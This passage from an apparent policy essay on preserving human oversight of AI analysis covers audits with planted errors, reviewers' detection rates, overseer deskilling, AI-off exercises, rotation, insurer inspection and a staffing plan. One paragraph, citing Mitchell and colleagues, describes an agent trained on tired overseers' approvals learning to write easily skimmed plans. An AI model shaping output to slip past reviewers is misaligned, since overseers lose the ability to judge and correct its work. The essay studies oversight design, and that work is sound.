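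An agency that doesn't notice the deskilling is worse off, because it does 249 audits believing it has a 95% chance of finding a serious error when the real chance is 78%. If the audits find nothing, the agency concludes that fewer than 2% of its assessments are seriously wrong, but the result is also compatible with a rate of almost 4%.

Reviewers in experiments often catch less than 60% of errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an AI agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the visible tests didn't reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 defects. *EduPanel* (2026) reports that experts who reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors, including 29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest.

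| Reviewers | Hidden errors they dealt with | Audits needed if 2% of assessments are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner programmers | 17% | About 900 |
| Intermediate programmers | 39% | About 380 |
| Advanced programmers | 57% | About 260 |
| Experts on teaching videos | 44% | About 340 |

Only six of the programmers described themselves as beginners and seven as advanced, so these rates are rough. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference to how many defects people fixed, so experience with the tool apparently didn't make up for a lack of programming skill.

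To measure its auditors' recognition rate, an agency has to plant errors in some of the files and count how many the auditors catch. It can't rely on asking them, because people can be confident in work whose errors they missed. In 79% of the cases where the programmers missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Planting errors also helps keep the audit from becoming a formality, because an auditor who has seen a hundred clean files may stop opening the original reports.

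The audits will produce many false alarms. The teaching experts wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct ratings. At that rate, 249 audits would produce about 24 false alarms and three real errors, and a second person would have to tell them apart.

The foreign ministry writes only 100 major assessments a year, so it would need two and a half years to audit 249, even if it audited every one. To finish sooner, it would have to include routine AI assessments or look for smaller, more common errors. If 10% of assessments contained such an error, 49 audits would be enough.

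Auditors can find errors faster by focusing on cases where analysts and the AI disagree. In the earlier example, these cases made up 26% of the questions and contained eight of the AI's ten errors. If the same pattern held here, about 80 audits would be enough instead of 249. But these audits can't reveal errors that the analysts and the AI share.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food-aid payments, illustrates the value of having people also review cases the AI doesn't flag. Reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target, even when the AI caught every error it could detect. Adding ordinary human review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised that number to 27.

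Utah's trial of an AI system that renews prescriptions has a schedule for reducing physicians' checks as experience accumulates. Physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase that samples 10% of cases and a third with random sampling. TechTarget reports that physicians mostly agreed with the AI, but their agreement isn't independent evidence because they were reviewing its recommendation. A ministry could reduce its audits gradually in the same way, provided that it never stopped them entirely.

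### When checking wears down the checker

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent carries out many steps on its own while its overseer approves requests and skims long records. The overseer gets less practice at the underlying work and so becomes worse at judging it. If a tired overseer approves anything fluent and developers then train the agent on those approvals, the agent also learns to write plans that are easy to skim.

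Their remedies include several of the arrangements described here.

| Who acts | Measures that Mitchell and colleagues propose |
|---|---|
| Developers | Record users' own view first, and let them decide whether to see the AI's answer |
| Developers | At important moments, ask what evidence would change the user's mind, and block risky steps until someone has verified them |
| Developers | Present related actions together for review, and automate checks that need no judgement |
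| Employers | Have staff regularly do the underlying task without AI, and train them to notice AI errors and their own fatigue |
| Employers | Limit the length of sessions, share long tasks between people, and rotate staff between assisted and unaided work |
| Employers | Keep oversight away from people who benefit from approval, and drop targets that reward speed |
| Both | Plant known errors, audit past decisions, and watch for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay high |

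This position paper doesn't test the measures. Its evidence for skill loss comes partly from small or disputed studies, including the one on essay writing and brain connectivity. The argument also fits an AI adviser less well than an agent. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to AI as they did to search engines by pointing out that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions. The ministry's system mostly returns documents, so it is more like a search engine.

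In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note that people are poor at long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward accepting AI output quickly. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. When they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the job to the other. A ministry that adds a second signature to every AI assessment runs the same risk.

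Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring the overseers causes problems. It is workplace surveillance, and managers may use the data in appraisals. Analysts who know that short reviews look bad can leave a file open without reading it.

### Exercises with the AI switched off

In an exercise, the agency blocks its AI for a day or two and asks the fallback team for a judgement by the next morning. The team must work from the original reports, without using the archive's AI-written entries. This can expose gaps that are hard to see in a written plan, such as a contact list that exists only inside the AI system.

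Exercises test a fallback well but do little to maintain it. Park and colleagues also simulated AI failures and found that skill rose from 0.127 with a perfectly reliable AI to only 0.16 when the AI was unavailable 5% of the time, and to 0.346 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time. Four exercise days a year are less than 2% of an analyst's working time, so they would hardly help, even in a model that makes interruptions look very valuable.

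Exercises may not keep people alert for long either. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in an obvious AI failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, but it gives agencies little reason to expect that an exercise will make analysts more careful months later.

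Exercises become a formality when everyone knows the date and scenario in advance and everyone passes. Some should be unannounced, with someone from outside the agency choosing the question and scoring the answer. The agency should also expect some failures. If the team has passed ten exercises in a row, the next one should be harder.

### Rotation and tests of unaided skill

Analysts could take turns on the permanent team, perhaps for three years at a time. This would spread the skill beyond a dozen people and stop the team from becoming a place for those nobody else wants. But a specialist who switches to a different country every three years never gets to know any of them well. Analysts should therefore stay on the same country as they rotate between assisted and unaided work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of rotation, but there is still no evidence that it preserves skill.

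The agency also needs to test analysts regularly without AI, because people's work with AI overstates what they can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* found this for logic puzzles. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) adds that AI can make practice records and portfolios look equally good whether or not the person has built any skill.

In a suitable test, an analyst gets the raw reports from an old and obscure case and has half a day to write an assessment. Colleagues then mark it without knowing who wrote it. In another test, the analyst looks for errors hidden in AI assessments.

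Such tests measure groups much better than individuals. If 30 analysts each look for 20 planted errors and find 60% of them, the group's score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the agency could detect a fall of six points between two years. One analyst's score has a standard error of 11 points, which is too large for a fair appraisal. Reporting only group results would also give analysts less reason to fear the test or prepare specially for it. The agency has to keep replacing the cases, or analysts will soon score well by remembering them.

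### Could insurers do the inspecting?

Private consultancies have a further problem because their clients can't tell from a polished report whether anyone there could still catch the AI's mistakes. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, models a way for clients to find out, in which the consultancy promises to pay damages if an AI error harms them. A firm whose staff still catch errors expects to pay less often, so it can afford a promise that would be too expensive for a firm that only pretends to have kept its skill.

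A promise is worth only as much as the client can collect, which depends on the firm's own capital and its insurer's. If the insurer never inspects the firm, it charges skilled and unskilled firms the same premium. The insured part of the promise then costs both the same and tells the client nothing. In Bauer's model, the capital that helps clients tell the two apart is at most:

informative capital = own capital + (1 + mark-up) × audit precision × insurer's capital

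The mark-up is what the insurer charges above its expected losses, and audit precision is the chance that an inspection reveals whether the firm has kept its skill. Suppose the firm has $1 million, the insurer has $10 million and there is no mark-up. The informative capital is then $1 million without inspection, $6 million if audit precision is 50% and $11 million if it is 100%. Without inspection, more insurance lets firms make bigger promises but doesn't widen the range of contracts for which a promise separates skilled firms from the rest.

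Inspection also gives firms more reason to keep the skill. When an insurer charges every firm in the profession the same, skilled firms subsidise unskilled ones. In Bauer's example, the skilled firm keeps 49% of the gain from certification if nobody inspects, and 97% if the insurer inspects fully. But if the inspection results leak to clients, they can rely on the results directly and no longer need the promise.

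The model is theoretical and uses no data from any insurer, and Bauer works at a compliance consultancy, which could benefit from more inspections. The model's inspector checks training logs, drills and staff rosters, which would look much the same if the drills did nothing to maintain skill. An insurer would learn more by planting errors and seeing whether staff catch them. The scheme also needs harm that a client can prove, which is easier with a mistranslated contract than with a forecast of a 4% chance. A foreign ministry can't buy this kind of insurance against a missed mobilisation, but the legislature that funds its analysts, like the client in Bauer's model, learns little about their skill by paying for them unless someone tests it.

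### A plan for an agency of 300 analysts

Suppose a mid-sized agency employs 300 analysts, who each work 220 days and cost $250,000 a year. It produces 100 major assessments and several thousand routine ones a year with the AI's help. About 40 of the analysts are in their first three years. The agency could combine all six arrangements as follows.

| Arrangement | What the agency does each year | Full-time posts |
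|---|---|---|
| Permanent team | Assigns 12 analysts to work without the AI, two on each of six subjects | 12.0 |
| Judgement first | Has two analysts spend a day each on every major assessment before they see the AI's | 0.9 |
| Work without AI | Gives the 40 recruits one AI-free day a week, and 18 experienced reservists one a fortnight | 9.8 |
| Audits | Audits 250 random assessments and 50 with planted errors, and has a second person review objections | 0.9 |
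| Exercises | Runs two exercises of two days each for the team and the reservists | 0.5 |
| Rotation and tests | Replaces four team members, and tests the team, reservists, recruits and 30 randomly chosen others | 0.9 |
| Total | | 25.0 |

The plan uses 25 posts, or about 8% of the analysts, and costs $6.25 million a year. The true cost is probably lower, because the recruits and reservists still produce assessments on their AI-free days. Under the same assumptions as for the 200-person corps, the plan would pay for itself if a serious error cost more than about $830 million. If such a small group caught only 10% of serious errors instead of 30%, that threshold would rise to $2.5 billion.

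The agency can use the planted errors to decide when to change the plan. With 50 a year, it can tell whether its auditors recognise about 60% of errors or only 30%. If the rate falls towards 30%, the agency should temporarily double the audits and give the auditors more unaided work. It should also send the group results to the legislature, so that a director can't let the auditors' skill decline unnoticed.

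The plan leaves large gaps. About 230 analysts get no regular practice without AI, and the agency would learn of their decline only from the 30 it tests. The audits would probably miss rare errors. If one assessment in 1,000 were slanted, and auditors recognised 60% of the slanted ones they checked, 250 audits would have only a 14% chance of finding one. The plan also doesn't replace an embassy that closes or a source who stops reporting, and the team can't correct a mistake it shares with the AI.

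The fallback is also limited. Thirty people could brief the minister on six subjects for a few weeks, but they couldn't read everything the AI reads or keep the whole agency going for months. If a crisis came in a country outside those subjects, the agency might have nobody who had recently assessed that country without AI.
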